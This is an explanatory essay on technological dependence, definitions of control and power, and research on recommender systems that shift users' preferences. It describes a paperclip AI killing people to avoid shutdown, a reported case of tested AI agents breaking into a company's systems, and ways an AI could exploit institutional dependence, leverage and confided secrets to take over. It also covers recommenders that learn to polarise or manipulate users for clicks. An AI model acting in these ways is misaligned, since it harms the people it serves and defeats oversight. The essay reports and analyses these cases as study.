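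Governments also make choices about technology. Zachary describes how American laws of the 1990s largely exempted internet businesses from taxes and from liability for harm caused by content. Those laws helped create the web that people now depend on. In the 1970s, fear of new technologies sometimes led people to support bans, most notably on nuclear power.

Critics of determinism add that the belief can be self-fulfilling, because people who think they can't affect a technology stop trying. Zachary gives an example of how a warning can start a race. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from mines it had seized. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs to beat Germany to them. Germany never made a sustained effort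 to build one. A company that says its rivals leave it no choice may similarly help create the race it describes.

Determinists might have claimed support from Langdon Winner's work on technology's requirements, but Winner was not impressed by the scholars' alternative. In an essay from about 25 years ago that Zachary quotes, he accepted that their methods were good for reconstructing past choices but found them "distinctly impotent" for dealing with present ones. He observed that nearly everyone outside the universities still believed that people must scramble to keep up with technology. Zachary thinks this remains true, and cites the American senator Bernie Sanders, who speaks of AI as a force acting on workers from outside. But Sanders also proposes a 32-hour week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy, so he evidently thinks that people can do something about AI's effects.

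The scholars are more convincing about the past, since the courier's app could have been different. But their criticism helps her less now, because the investors, managers, programmers and perhaps restaurant owners who negotiated over the app finished before she downloaded it. Users in general shape technology, but a particular user may not be able to. A weaker form of Winner's point about requirements also holds, because a city that people could have built around trams may still be very hard to cross without a car.

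### AI as normal technology

The best-known recent application of these ideas to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They reject determinism, especially the idea that AI itself determines its own future. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is much more advanced than it was in 2025, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising it.

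Their case rests on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to change how they work. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are two years old and many more people use chatbots today, but the distinction between trying AI and reorganising work around it still matters.

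Narayanan and Kapoor also give examples of people judging and restraining automated systems. A tool made by the American company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One reason was that it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it less useful as an early warning. After the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules allowed trading to halt automatically. These cases count against Kaczynski's assumption that people who can't make a system's decisions can't judge them either. They also show that people may judge a system only after it has done some damage.

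Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example, the electrification of American factories, is less reassuring than they suggest. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. People had time to adapt, and their decisions mattered, but they also rebuilt their workplaces to suit a technology, as Winner would have predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that workers gained autonomy in the process. But even a slow change may leave people unable to go back, and few factories could now return to steam.

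*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean harmless or predictable. It admits that AI companions, and the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users, had surprised most observers. Its restated thesis is that AI does good or harm when people put it to use, so individuals, organisations and governments have many chances to influence the result. The paper accepts that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI systems learned to improve themselves.

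Parts of the guide fit Butler's view. Narayanan and Kapoor write that in law and scientific research, competition can turn the time that AI saves into an arms race that doesn't benefit society. For example, if one law firm uses AI to file twice as many motions, the other side needs AI to answer them. They also accept that new AI tools now reach everyone at once, so not using them has become an active choice, and that people constantly hear they will fall behind if they refuse. People in these cases can still choose not to use AI, but refusing is harder than it used to be.

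They also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, this offers little protection from indirect control. The courier's app can lower her rating until long trips are in her interest, so it doesn't need to persuade her to act against her interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the framework since then. Their *At a glance* lists an essay from June 2026 that applies it to software engineers and one from May 2026 on whether AI's risks call for extraordinary government intervention. It also lists a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Akash Kapur on the risk of "enterprise lock-in", in which businesses find it hard to leave an AI supplier. This worry about dependence fits the framework easily, since electricity suppliers can exploit customers who have nowhere else to go.

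A critical reply from 2026, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the original essay is still popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its writer admits to being one of them. That may well be so, but it isn't evidence against the essay. A better objection is that leverage matters only if people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. If institutions can't replace equipment that nearly everyone wants replaced, they may be just as slow to restrain a system that some powerful people want to keep.

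### A sewer that adjusts to each house

Comparisons with electricity and sewers are weaker for systems that adapt to the people who use them. A *recommender system*, the software that chooses what each person sees on a site such as YouTube, adjusts to each user to raise a measured quantity, such as the time they spend watching. If someone starts to lose interest, it tries something else. It therefore has a target and a way of correcting for deviations, while a sewer has neither and treats every house alike. The comparison still holds for the cable that carries the videos, because the cable doesn't adapt to viewers.

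This is a good reply to the claim that phones are just another utility, but it doesn't show that every adaptive system controls its users. A hearing aid can help its wearer hear better by adjusting to her and to a noisy room. *High-dimensional Metaverse Platforms and the Virtually Extended Self* argues that algorithms that learn about their users may extend people's thinking, for instance by helping them translate, remember or find their way.

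Having a measured target isn't enough for control either. A doctor treating high blood pressure takes a reading, prescribes a pill, then takes another reading and changes the dose. She adapts to each patient to move a number, and her patients depend on her. They are usually glad of it, because they want the number to fall too, and they can refuse the pills or see someone else. Suppose a drug company now pays her for every pill she prescribes. She may take the same readings and be just as friendly, but she is also trying to raise a number that her patients don't care about and probably don't know exists.

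The same test applies to a recommender system. People may spend more time on it because they like what it suggests, as its owner can often truthfully say, or because their own plans have failed, as when someone means to go to bed at eleven and is still watching at one. If she can tell the system to stop suggesting videos at half past ten, and it does, she is using it to carry out her plan. Otherwise, it is working against her. A system whose target is to keep people watching might add an hour to their evenings or only a minute, and if it rarely changes what they do, it doesn't have much control over them.

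The courier relies on her bicycle as much as on her app, since she can't deliver meals without either. The bicycle goes wherever she steers it, and it doesn't get harder to pedal when she turns down a job. An AI assistant could resemble either one. If its developer switched from training it to solve people's problems more often to training it to bring them back more often, it might look the same to its users.

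## Whether control needs a mind, and how dependence differs from an AI takeover

The courier's app, unlike her bicycle, responds when she turns down a job. An engineer could confirm this without knowing whether the app or the bicycle feels anything. Many people would still hesitate to say the app controls her, because they think a controller has to be conscious, or at least want something. Others think control requires neither. A thermostat is a useful test case because nobody disputes how it works.

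### Thermostats, torpedoes and cruise control

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting, and turns the heating on or off. Engineers call this *negative feedback*, which means measuring the gap between the actual state of something and a target, and acting to close it.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener made feedback the subject of a new science in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). He took the name from the Greek for "steersman", which also gave us "governor" through Latin. The steam engines of Butler's time had governors, spinning weights that reduced the steam when the engine ran too fast. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says Wiener understood control as using communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal. This description fits a thermostat as well as a person steering a boat, and it doesn't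 mention experience.

Wiener had already called some machines purposeful in a 1943 paper with Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow. One of their examples was a torpedo that homes in on its target. A gun serves the gunner's purpose, but its bullet can't follow a ship that turns. *The Things We Do* illustrates purpose with a car's cruise control, which holds a steady speed without the driver's help by giving the engine more fuel on a hill. The car would slow down if a driver kept the pedal still. The book also points out that "purpose" appears in the title of the 1943 paper but is almost missing from the index of *Cybernetics*, so Wiener may have found it an awkward word for what machines do.

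Control in this sense takes more than causing something to happen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this by contrasting remote control with ballistic trajectories (Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*). An archer causes an arrow to land where it does but can't change its course after letting go, while someone flying a drone by radio can correct its course until it lands.

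*Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) describes perfect control mathematically. It takes up an observation by the cosmologist George Ellis that, under feedback control, the outcome depends on the goal and not on how things started. If $C^*$ is the desired state, perfect control is a function $T$ that turns every possible state $s$ into it:

$$T(s) = C^* \quad \text{for every } s$$

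The paper calls this *conforming*. In *culling*, by contrast, the desired state survives and every other state goes to a "dead" state, 0:

$$\chi(s) = \begin{cases} C^* & \text{if } s = C^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the courier's company wants riders who accept long trips. It can lower the ratings of those who refuse until they accept, which is conforming, or close their accounts, which is culling. Either way, all its riders will soon accept long trips. But if the company only culls, the remaining riders may be people who already liked long trips. It has then controlled who is in its fleet without changing how any of them behaves. In practice, closing a few accounts probably frightens other riders into conforming. Competition had both effects on Butler's mill owners, who either bought the new looms or went out of business.

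### How much influence amounts to control

People also disagree about how reliable an influence must be to count as control, since no real app turns every refusal into an acceptance. *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency* (Winning, 2019) explains a high standard set by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher in 1969, under which a controller can definitely make something happen or definitely prevent it. Vitamin pills that make a cold less likely only influence whether someone catches one. By this standard, few apps control people, though most influence them. The looser definition used so far requires the influence to be reliable but not certain.

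Rescher also distinguished positive control, the power to bring about a result, from negative control, the power to prevent one. He imagined a pipe with two valves in a row, each operated by a different person. Either person can stop the water alone, but it flows only if both leave their valves open. Similarly, a meal arrives only if the company offers the job and a courier accepts it. But a courier has less power to stop the meal than the company does, because if she refuses the job, it goes to one of hundreds of other riders. If the company doesn't offer the job, the meal can still arrive only if the restaurant also uses a rival app.

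Winning notes that parts of the human nervous system exercise control well below the level of conscious goals, and that biologists explain even how cells work in terms of control. He defines control as influencing the right things in the right ways at the right times, where the standard for what is right can come from outside the system or from the system itself. Even a very simple system can have its own standard in his sense, but it must sort situations into types, ignore details that don't affect the sorting, and respond to each type in a set way. The courier's app sorts deliveries into punctual and late ones, ignores her sore hands, and adjusts her offers. On this account, it may have a rudimentary perspective on her work without experiencing anything.

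### Whether a controller has to want something

Dennett's definition in *Elbow Room* (1984) is more demanding. A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Someone flying a model aeroplane controls it because she can make it climb, turn or land as she chooses. If she can't make it climb when she wants it to, to that extent she doesn't control it.

"Wants" seems to exclude machines, but Dennett also allowed for states that are merely like desires. He often recommended what he called the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational being with beliefs and goals. *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books notes that he sometimes extended this to thermostats. In *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, Dennett (2018) also credited bacteria, oak trees and ants with a basic kind of self-control that requires sensitivity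 to their surroundings but nothing like consciousness, "unless we want to call automatic elevators conscious".

In the courier's case, the word "whichever" in Dennett's definition matters as much as "wants". Her app steers her towards accepting more jobs. If the company decided next month that it wanted her to work only on Friday nights, it could change the formula to steer her towards that. The company therefore fits the definition of a controller better than the app does, unless the app can also pick its own targets.

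Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably, as long as the goals would not have come about anyway. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, for example, however much people want it to happen. They call whatever sets the goals an *entity* and whatever it uses to achieve them a *system*. A thermostat is only a system, because a person chose the temperature. A company is an entity, although it isn't conscious, and so is an AI that shows enough goal-directed behaviour. Chin and colleagues say explicitly that nobody has to establish first that the AI is conscious.

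They also require an entity to have the means to succeed: a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and lesser goals that don't conflict with the main ones. In one of their examples, a delivery company sets its truck drivers' routes, while each driver decides how to drive the route and hand over the parcels. The company and the driver are both in control, but at different levels. The courier is likewise in control of how she gets across town, even when she has little say in which trips she makes.

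The line between entities and systems is blurry, as Chin and colleagues accept. They say that mathematics, as a field, has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, because an observer can infer this from what the field does. But an observer could also infer a thermostat's goal from what it does. If the thermostat doesn't count because a person set it, the courier's app may not count either, and perhaps nor does an AI assistant that a company trained. The distinction works better as a matter of degree. An assistant planning a conference may decide to book a particular hall, find that it is full, and look for another. Although somebody else wanted the conference, the assistant sets and replaces many lesser goals along the way, which a thermostat can't do.

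Experiments can partly settle whether a machine has a state that works like a goal. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) explains people's control over their actions by two conditions. The person would not have acted without the relevant mental state, such as an intention to raise an arm, and would still have acted with that state in similar circumstances. Engineers could test the courier's app in a similar way by changing its target and seeing whether the offers change. They could then restore the target and see whether the app steers riders towards it on both rainy and dry days. If it does, the target explains the app's behaviour better than a description of its circuits would.

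A thermostat would pass this test too, so passing doesn't show that a machine has a mind. The paper's definition of free will also requires that the AI is best explained as an intentional agent with alternatives to choose from. This requirement is reasonable but much harder to test.

### What consciousness adds

People who think control requires consciousness usually have responsibility in mind. In comments that the National Humanities Center published in 2010, the philosopher Neil Levy argued about this with Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland. Levy accepted that unconscious processes can be flexible and respond to a person's surroundings, but he thought people have the control that freedom requires only if consciousness helps cause what they do. On his theory, consciousness lets separate parts of the brain exchange information, so an action it helps cause expresses the whole person.

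Suhler and Churchland replied that unconscious processes are probably often well integrated too, as when someone plays basketball or argues rapidly with a colleague. Brain researchers can investigate how well integrated they are. But Suhler and Churchland couldn't see what evidence would show that only conscious actions fully express a person, and they suspected that Levy's claim was partly a definition.

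If Levy's view is correct, an app without consciousness isn't responsible for the courier's bad month, but it still caused it by lowering her rating until she took the long trips. Steering someone requires neither consciousness nor sentience, though consciousness may determine whether a controller deserves blame or gratitude, and sentience may determine whether anyone could wrong it by switching it off.

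### Power without intention

Theories of power differ in a similar way over whether power requires intention. Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defined power as the production of intended effects. By this definition, the app has no power unless it has intentions, and the company has power over the courier only where it gets the results it intended. If she also loses touch with her friends because all the good jobs are on Saturday nights, that doesn't count as an exercise of power, because the company didn't intend it.

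The political theorist Steven Lukes argued for a broader definition of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). In his view, one party exercises power over another when it affects the other contrary to the other's interests. It can do this by shaping what people want, or by doing nothing. Lukes discussed Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, where several companies made steel, acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and whose prosperity depended on the company, waited until 1962. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation had kept pollution off the city's agenda for years, with hardly any effort by the company.

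Whether U.S. Steel had power over Gary in Russell's sense depends on whether it intended the city's silence. For Lukes, it depends on whether the silence harmed the people of Gary and whether the company could have acted differently. His account therefore holds the courier's managers responsible for more. If their formula ruins her sleep and they could have chosen a better one, they have exercised power over her even if nobody at the company thought about sleep. The difficulty with this account is that somebody has to decide what is really in her interests, even when she disagrees.

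Lukes did not think power required intention, but he attributed it only to human beings, alone or in groups, because he wanted to be able to hold them responsible. The courier's app would have no power on his account either.

### Whether domination needs a dominator

Pettit's account of domination also requires an agent. In his view, a company can dominate people, but a system or network can't. Other theorists believe that social structures can dominate people even when no agent does. Karl Marx observed that workers without property can leave any particular employer, but still have to work for some employer. The courier with three apps to choose from is in much the same position.

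In John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man who has come to knock down his house with a tractor. The driver says his orders come from the bank, which gets its orders from somewhere in the East. When the farmer asks whom he can shoot, the driver says there may be nobody. Lukes and the political theorist Clarissa Hayward took the title of their dialogue "Nobody to Shoot?" (2008) from this scene. Lukes wanted to reserve the word "power" for cases in which somebody is responsible. Hayward argued that critics of power should also be able to object when an arrangement constrains people and nobody is responsible for it.

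Those who believe in structural domination can say that the farmer would still lose his house if another driver or banker took over. Their opponents can answer that somebody signed the eviction order, and that blaming a structure excuses that person. Pettit's definition supports the opponents, since only something with a will can have the power to interfere at will. But the definition only settles what to call the farmer's situation. For helping him, it matters more whether a kinder bank could have let him stay or every bank would have had to evict him. If every bank would have had to, he needs a change in the rules for all banks, and a right to appeal his own bank's decision would achieve little.

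### The case for treating AI as an actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further than Lukes and argue that some AI systems now wield power themselves. They propose treating these systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They describe this as a functional claim and set aside whether AI is conscious. They point out that courts allowed companies to sign contracts and be sued without first having to find that companies have souls.

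By their test, something is an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. Their examples include fraud software that leads a bank to freeze an account, and navigation software that leads millions of drivers to change their routes. A market fails the test because it is only the combined behaviour of many participants and produces no identifiable decisions of its own. The competition in Butler's argument is therefore not an actor, though the courier's app probably is.

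The test is too easy to pass. Drivers arrange their behaviour around a traffic light, treat red as a decision that needs a response, and can't override it. But hardly anyone would count traffic lights as a power in society alongside the state, because a public authority controls them. To distinguish AI systems from traffic lights, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues need to show that these systems have power independently of their owners. Their reasons include that designers can't fully predict or explain what the systems do, and that organisations find the systems hard to remove. These are good reasons to regulate AI differently from traffic lights. But unpredictability doesn't show that a system has independent power, since a company can have power over couriers whose behaviour it can't fully predict.

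Unlike a company, fraud software owns nothing, so a customer who won a case against it could not collect any money. If everyone came to regard the software as the one that froze the account, the customer might also find it harder to get compensation from the bank. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues discuss this "responsibility gap", in which a system makes a decision and nobody fully answers for it, and think that calling AI an actor makes the gap easier to see. That may be true, but saying that the bank froze the account, as Rehak would, makes it clearer whom to sue.

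### Which disagreements are about words

Whether a thermostat controls a room depends on what "control" means. On Wiener's account it does, while on Chin and colleagues' account the person who set the thermostat controls the room by means of it. No experiment could decide between these accounts, because two people can agree on every fact about the thermostat and still disagree about the word. Much of the dispute between Russell and Lukes is also about a word, as is the question of whether to call a structure's effects domination.

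As another example, Chin and colleagues cite two theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can only disturb a social system, not control it, and should learn to work with it by observing how it operates and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who does this well enough to get the desired result is in control by their definition. The two sides recommend much the same behaviour but disagree about whether to call it control.

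Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether the courier's rating falls when she refuses long trips, and whether she then accepts more of them. We can also ask whether the app would keep steering her if she changed her habits to avoid it, and whether a new owner could run it differently and stay in business. Evidence on these questions would show how the app affects her, whatever we call that effect.

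The definition of control can still matter in practice. If a law forbade only intentional control, a company could defend itself by showing that nobody meant to keep riders working past midnight. A law that covered foreseeable effects would give the riders a better chance of winning. People who agree about the facts and the definitions may disagree about which law is better because they disagree about what companies owe the people who depend on them.

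### Dependence and takeover compared

An AI takeover would also involve control, but it differs from the courier's situation in several ways.

| | Indirect control through dependence | AI takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the steering | Software that pursues a company's targets, often under pressure from competitors | An AI system, by its own actions |
| Does an AI pursue an aim against people's wishes? | Not necessarily; the software may do just what its owner wants | Yes |
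| Is there a moment of loss? | Usually not; people lose their alternatives one at a time | Usually, though people might recognise it only later |
| What part does consent play? | People agree to each step, often because refusing costs too much | People don't consent, or do so only because the AI deceives them |
| Who is responsible? | Mainly the owners, and governments that could have set limits | Mainly those who built and released the AI; its own share depends on whether it can be a moral agent |
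| What would stop it? | Real alternatives, rights of appeal, and rules that bind every company | Safeguards beforehand; afterwards, shutting the AI down if people still can |

Consciousness isn't in the table because it doesn't separate the two columns. A takeover requires an AI that pursues an aim against people's wishes and is capable enough to succeed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent AI aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people to prevent them from switching it off, or to use the material in their bodies. It wouldn't need malice or any enjoyment of paperclips to do this, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruptions.

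METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that AI agents being tested had broken into an outside company's systems in July 2026. One can describe such a break-in, and judge how dangerous it was, without claiming anything about what the agents experienced.

A conscious AI could just as well belong in the dependence column. If the courier's company installed an assistant that felt sorry for her whenever it offered her a bad job, the courier would still have the same job to accept or refuse. The company would also have to consider how it was treating the assistant.

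Some losses of control are neither dependence nor takeover. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if fake evidence made with AI overwhelms the courts. The courts then fail to do what people want from them, but the software that produced the evidence doesn't run them. Chin and colleagues also summarise work by Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways in which a takeover could disempower people. In the first, the only one that closely resembles being ruled, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In the other two, they undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the key role in determining humanity's future.

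### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, political institutions and trust, until an event that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

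Kasirzadeh thinks most discussion of existential risk has neglected the accumulative path, partly because researchers tend to put "existential" and "social" risks in separate categories. The smaller disruptions include manipulation, misinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and unemployment. Each is serious, but writers on existential risk usually regard them as too limited or too easy to recover from to threaten civilisation. Kasirzadeh replies that they can interact. For example, people who have stopped trusting official information may ignore a genuine warning about a cyberattack on their bank.

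Kasirzadeh mentions Butler in a brief history of fears about machines, as she introduces the conventional, decisive view. But the takeover he described was gradual.

The accumulative path differs from dependence, however, because it ends in collapse. People could depend on machines for centuries, and owners could steer them through that dependence, without anything collapsing. The collapse also distinguishes the accumulative path from gradual disempowerment, in which the economy might thrive while people lost their influence over it. Nor can we tell from the speed of a loss whether an AI is pursuing an aim of its own. The machines people depend on can fail suddenly, as they do in a blackout, and an AI could prepare a takeover over many years by acquiring money and access a little at a time.

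### How dependence could make a takeover easier

An AI that tried to seize power would find it easier in a society that already relied on it. It wouldn't have to break into a bank's systems if the bank already let it approve payments. Like Harari's lawyer, the AI would get its power from its position inside institutions. Those institutions would have agreed to let it do the work, but not to how it then used its position.

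Dependence would also give such an AI leverage, because people hesitate to switch off a system that keeps a hospital running. Emerson noticed that power gained through dependence can extend beyond the dealings that created it, so an AI that managed a city's electricity could demand something unrelated to electricity.

People might also be slower to notice a loss of control through dependence than a takeover. Chin and colleagues list ways AI can interfere with each part of the loop people need to stay in control. It can select the information they use to understand the world, weaken their decision-making skills through lack of practice, and leave organisations with too few staff to act.

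People who confide in an assistant give it another advantage, because what they reveal can be used to manipulate them. Dennett quotes the writer Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett agrees, but adds that loving them includes protecting them from anyone who would control him, so he must keep some of his thoughts private. An AI with information about what frightened each of a hospital's managers could use it to choose which of them to approach first.

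Dependence does not necessarily lead to takeover. People can rely on ordinary software for decades without its ever pursuing an aim of its own, and an AI could in principle attack people who had never relied on it. How much dependence would help an attacker also varies with whether people rely on one system or several. A hospital that uses separate systems for its pharmacy, payroll and doors is harder to seize than one that uses the same AI for all three. Products with different names may still run on the same AI. If all three delivery apps in the courier's town rent the same AI model, she can switch between them every week and still get her jobs from that model.

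## How far platforms and chatbots steer people without intending to

Software can change what people want as a by-product of doing a simpler job. Recommender systems, the best-studied case, learn from people's past behaviour which items increase a quantity such as clicks. Engineers don't specify how the items should affect the people who see them. But if some items make people more likely to click later, a system that counts those later clicks will tend to show those items.

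### An example with fifty showings

Suppose, with invented figures, that a site will show a user fifty items, each either calm or outrage-provoking. She clicks on calm items 35 per cent of the time, however many she has seen. She clicks on the first outrage-provoking item only 30 per cent of the time, but each one she sees makes her 2 percentage points more likely to click on the next, up to a limit of 70 per cent.

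Fifty calm items earn 17.5 expected clicks. If the site shows only outrage, her click rate climbs from 30 to 70 per cent over the first 21 items, averaging 50 per cent, and then stays at 70 for the other 29:

$$21 \times 0.50 + 29 \times 0.70 = 30.8$$

A system that plans only one item ahead shows a calm item all fifty times, because the chance of a click is 35 per cent for a calm item and 30 per cent for outrage. A system that maximises total clicks shows outrage from the start. Its expected clicks are slightly lower on each of the first three items and higher from the fourth, and its total has caught up by the sixth. Planning seven items ahead would therefore be enough to make outrage the better choice.

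By the end, the user clicks on outrage more than twice as often as she did at first, although nobody wrote an instruction about anger. The two systems have the same goal and differ only in how many future clicks they count.

A system that looks only one step ahead is not completely safe either. Recommenders often show a few items at random to find out what people like. If this user gets three outrage items that way, her click rate for the next one is 36 per cent, which makes outrage the better choice even when only the next click counts. The system will then raise her click rate for outrage to 70 per cent without any planning.

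The result depends on the assumption that outrage makes her want more outrage. If it tired her instead, a system that planned ahead would ration it.

### Research on preference shifts

A system judged on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It might do the latter by changing what individual users like, or by driving away users whose tastes are hard to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when training leads a system to improve its score by changing its users in these ways.

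A system that learns only from immediate results normally behaves as if it had nothing to gain from changing its users. Krueger and colleagues showed that a routine change to how the system is trained can alter that behavior. In *population-based training*, engineers train many copies of a system at once and periodically replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learns only from immediate results, but the copies that remain are those that did well over a longer period, including those that happened to make their own later work easier.

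Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on the current round should never cooperate. Agents almost never cooperated without the replacement step, but they often did when it was used with large populations. In a toy news site, the replacement step made predictions accurate sooner and made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among systems that were already more than 60 per cent accurate. The researchers also tried moving the copies between environments, so that no copy could benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked in the games but not in the news site.

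Companies do something similar when they compare two versions of a feed for several weeks and keep the one whose users return more often. A version that makes people more excitable may win, even though it optimises only one step ahead and nobody designed it to have that effect. In the example above, the outrage feed would win a fifty-item trial by 30.8 clicks to 17.5.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes moved towards whatever they expected to see more of. A system that planned ahead scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for one that didn't. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by the users' original tastes, the system that didn't plan ahead scored 1.99 and the one that did scored −0.08, meaning its recommendations had almost no value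 by those tastes.

The one-step system moved tastes in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues also trained a planning system with a penalty for moving users away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Its engagement fell to 5.28, but its score judged by users' original tastes rose to 6.21. The improvement therefore sacrificed little engagement, at least compared with the one-step system. The researchers accept that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and that real people's tastes change in more complicated ways. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurred in practice.

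In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a system that recommended political news. They assumed that seeing articles from the other side makes people keener on articles from their own, as some studies of social media suggest. The system made 30 recommendations to each user and learned to use roughly the first quarter to identify the user's side. It then recommended mostly articles from the opposite side, which the user rarely clicked. For the second half, it recommended articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked more. It didn't do this with centrists, because provoking them would not have led to more clicks.

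However, the strategy earned only about as many clicks as a crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the system kept learning to polarise people when a harmless method would have done about as well. But it also means that a company in this position could stop polarising its users without losing many clicks.

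Under one definition, a system engages in *user tampering* if it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations not affected users' opinions. The definition is good, but researchers can apply it directly only in a simulation, because no company can switch off the effect its recommendations have on real people.

### Which real systems plan ahead

Many large recommenders seem to choose items based only on the user's predicted immediate response. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly train a model to predict the chance that someone will briefly engage with each item, then show the items with the highest chance. X's published code fits this description. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes how the "For You" feed gathers about 1,700 posts and uses models to predict how likely the user is to engage with each one in various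 ways. When X first released code in 2023, the accompanying documentation gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, and 150 times if the post's author then engaged with the reply. These weights favour posts that start conversations, and presumably arguments too, without any planning by the system.

The code X released in January 2026 also ranks posts by predicted engagement, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Outsiders can't be sure that this is all X does. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 version relies on models, lists or settings that X hadn't published. By then, X's language model, Grok, had taken over some of the moderation, labelling and ranking, and its instructions were secret.

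Some companies do plan further ahead. *Impatient Bandits* mentions an audio app that used a "stickiness" model to forecast how strong a habit a user would form of listening to an item. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that estimates the whole future value of the relationship between a viewer and a video-maker. The researchers expect the relationship to progress from clicking to watching, following and finally sending paid gifts. Because gifts occur in only about 0.01 per cent of cases, the system learns partly from clicks, which occur in about 3 per cent. It then moves each video-maker up or down the viewer's ranking.

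Li and colleagues report that live tests of this system raised both user satisfaction and the company's profits. Of the systems described here, it is the closest to the example system that maximises total clicks. But we can't tell from the higher profits whether Li's system turned viewers into people who send gifts or merely found the video-makers they would have paid anyway.

Systems like this may become more common. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender trained to get the best result over a whole visit. It beat ordinary methods on estimates of long-term value, but those estimates came from recorded data, not live users. Switching a large existing system to this kind of training is costly and risky, however, as *RecoMind* (2025) explains. Planning over one visit is also much less ambitious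 than planning over months.

### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Simulations can't show how much real feeds change people, so researchers have altered the feeds of volunteers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and academics ran the largest such experiments around the 2020 American presidential election and published the first results in 2023.

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues recruited 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. For three months, they gave a random group a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These people spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political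 knowledge and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the feed's ranking but cut the share of posts from like-minded sources from about 54 per cent to 36 per cent for some of the 23,377 users in the experiment. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but small effects.

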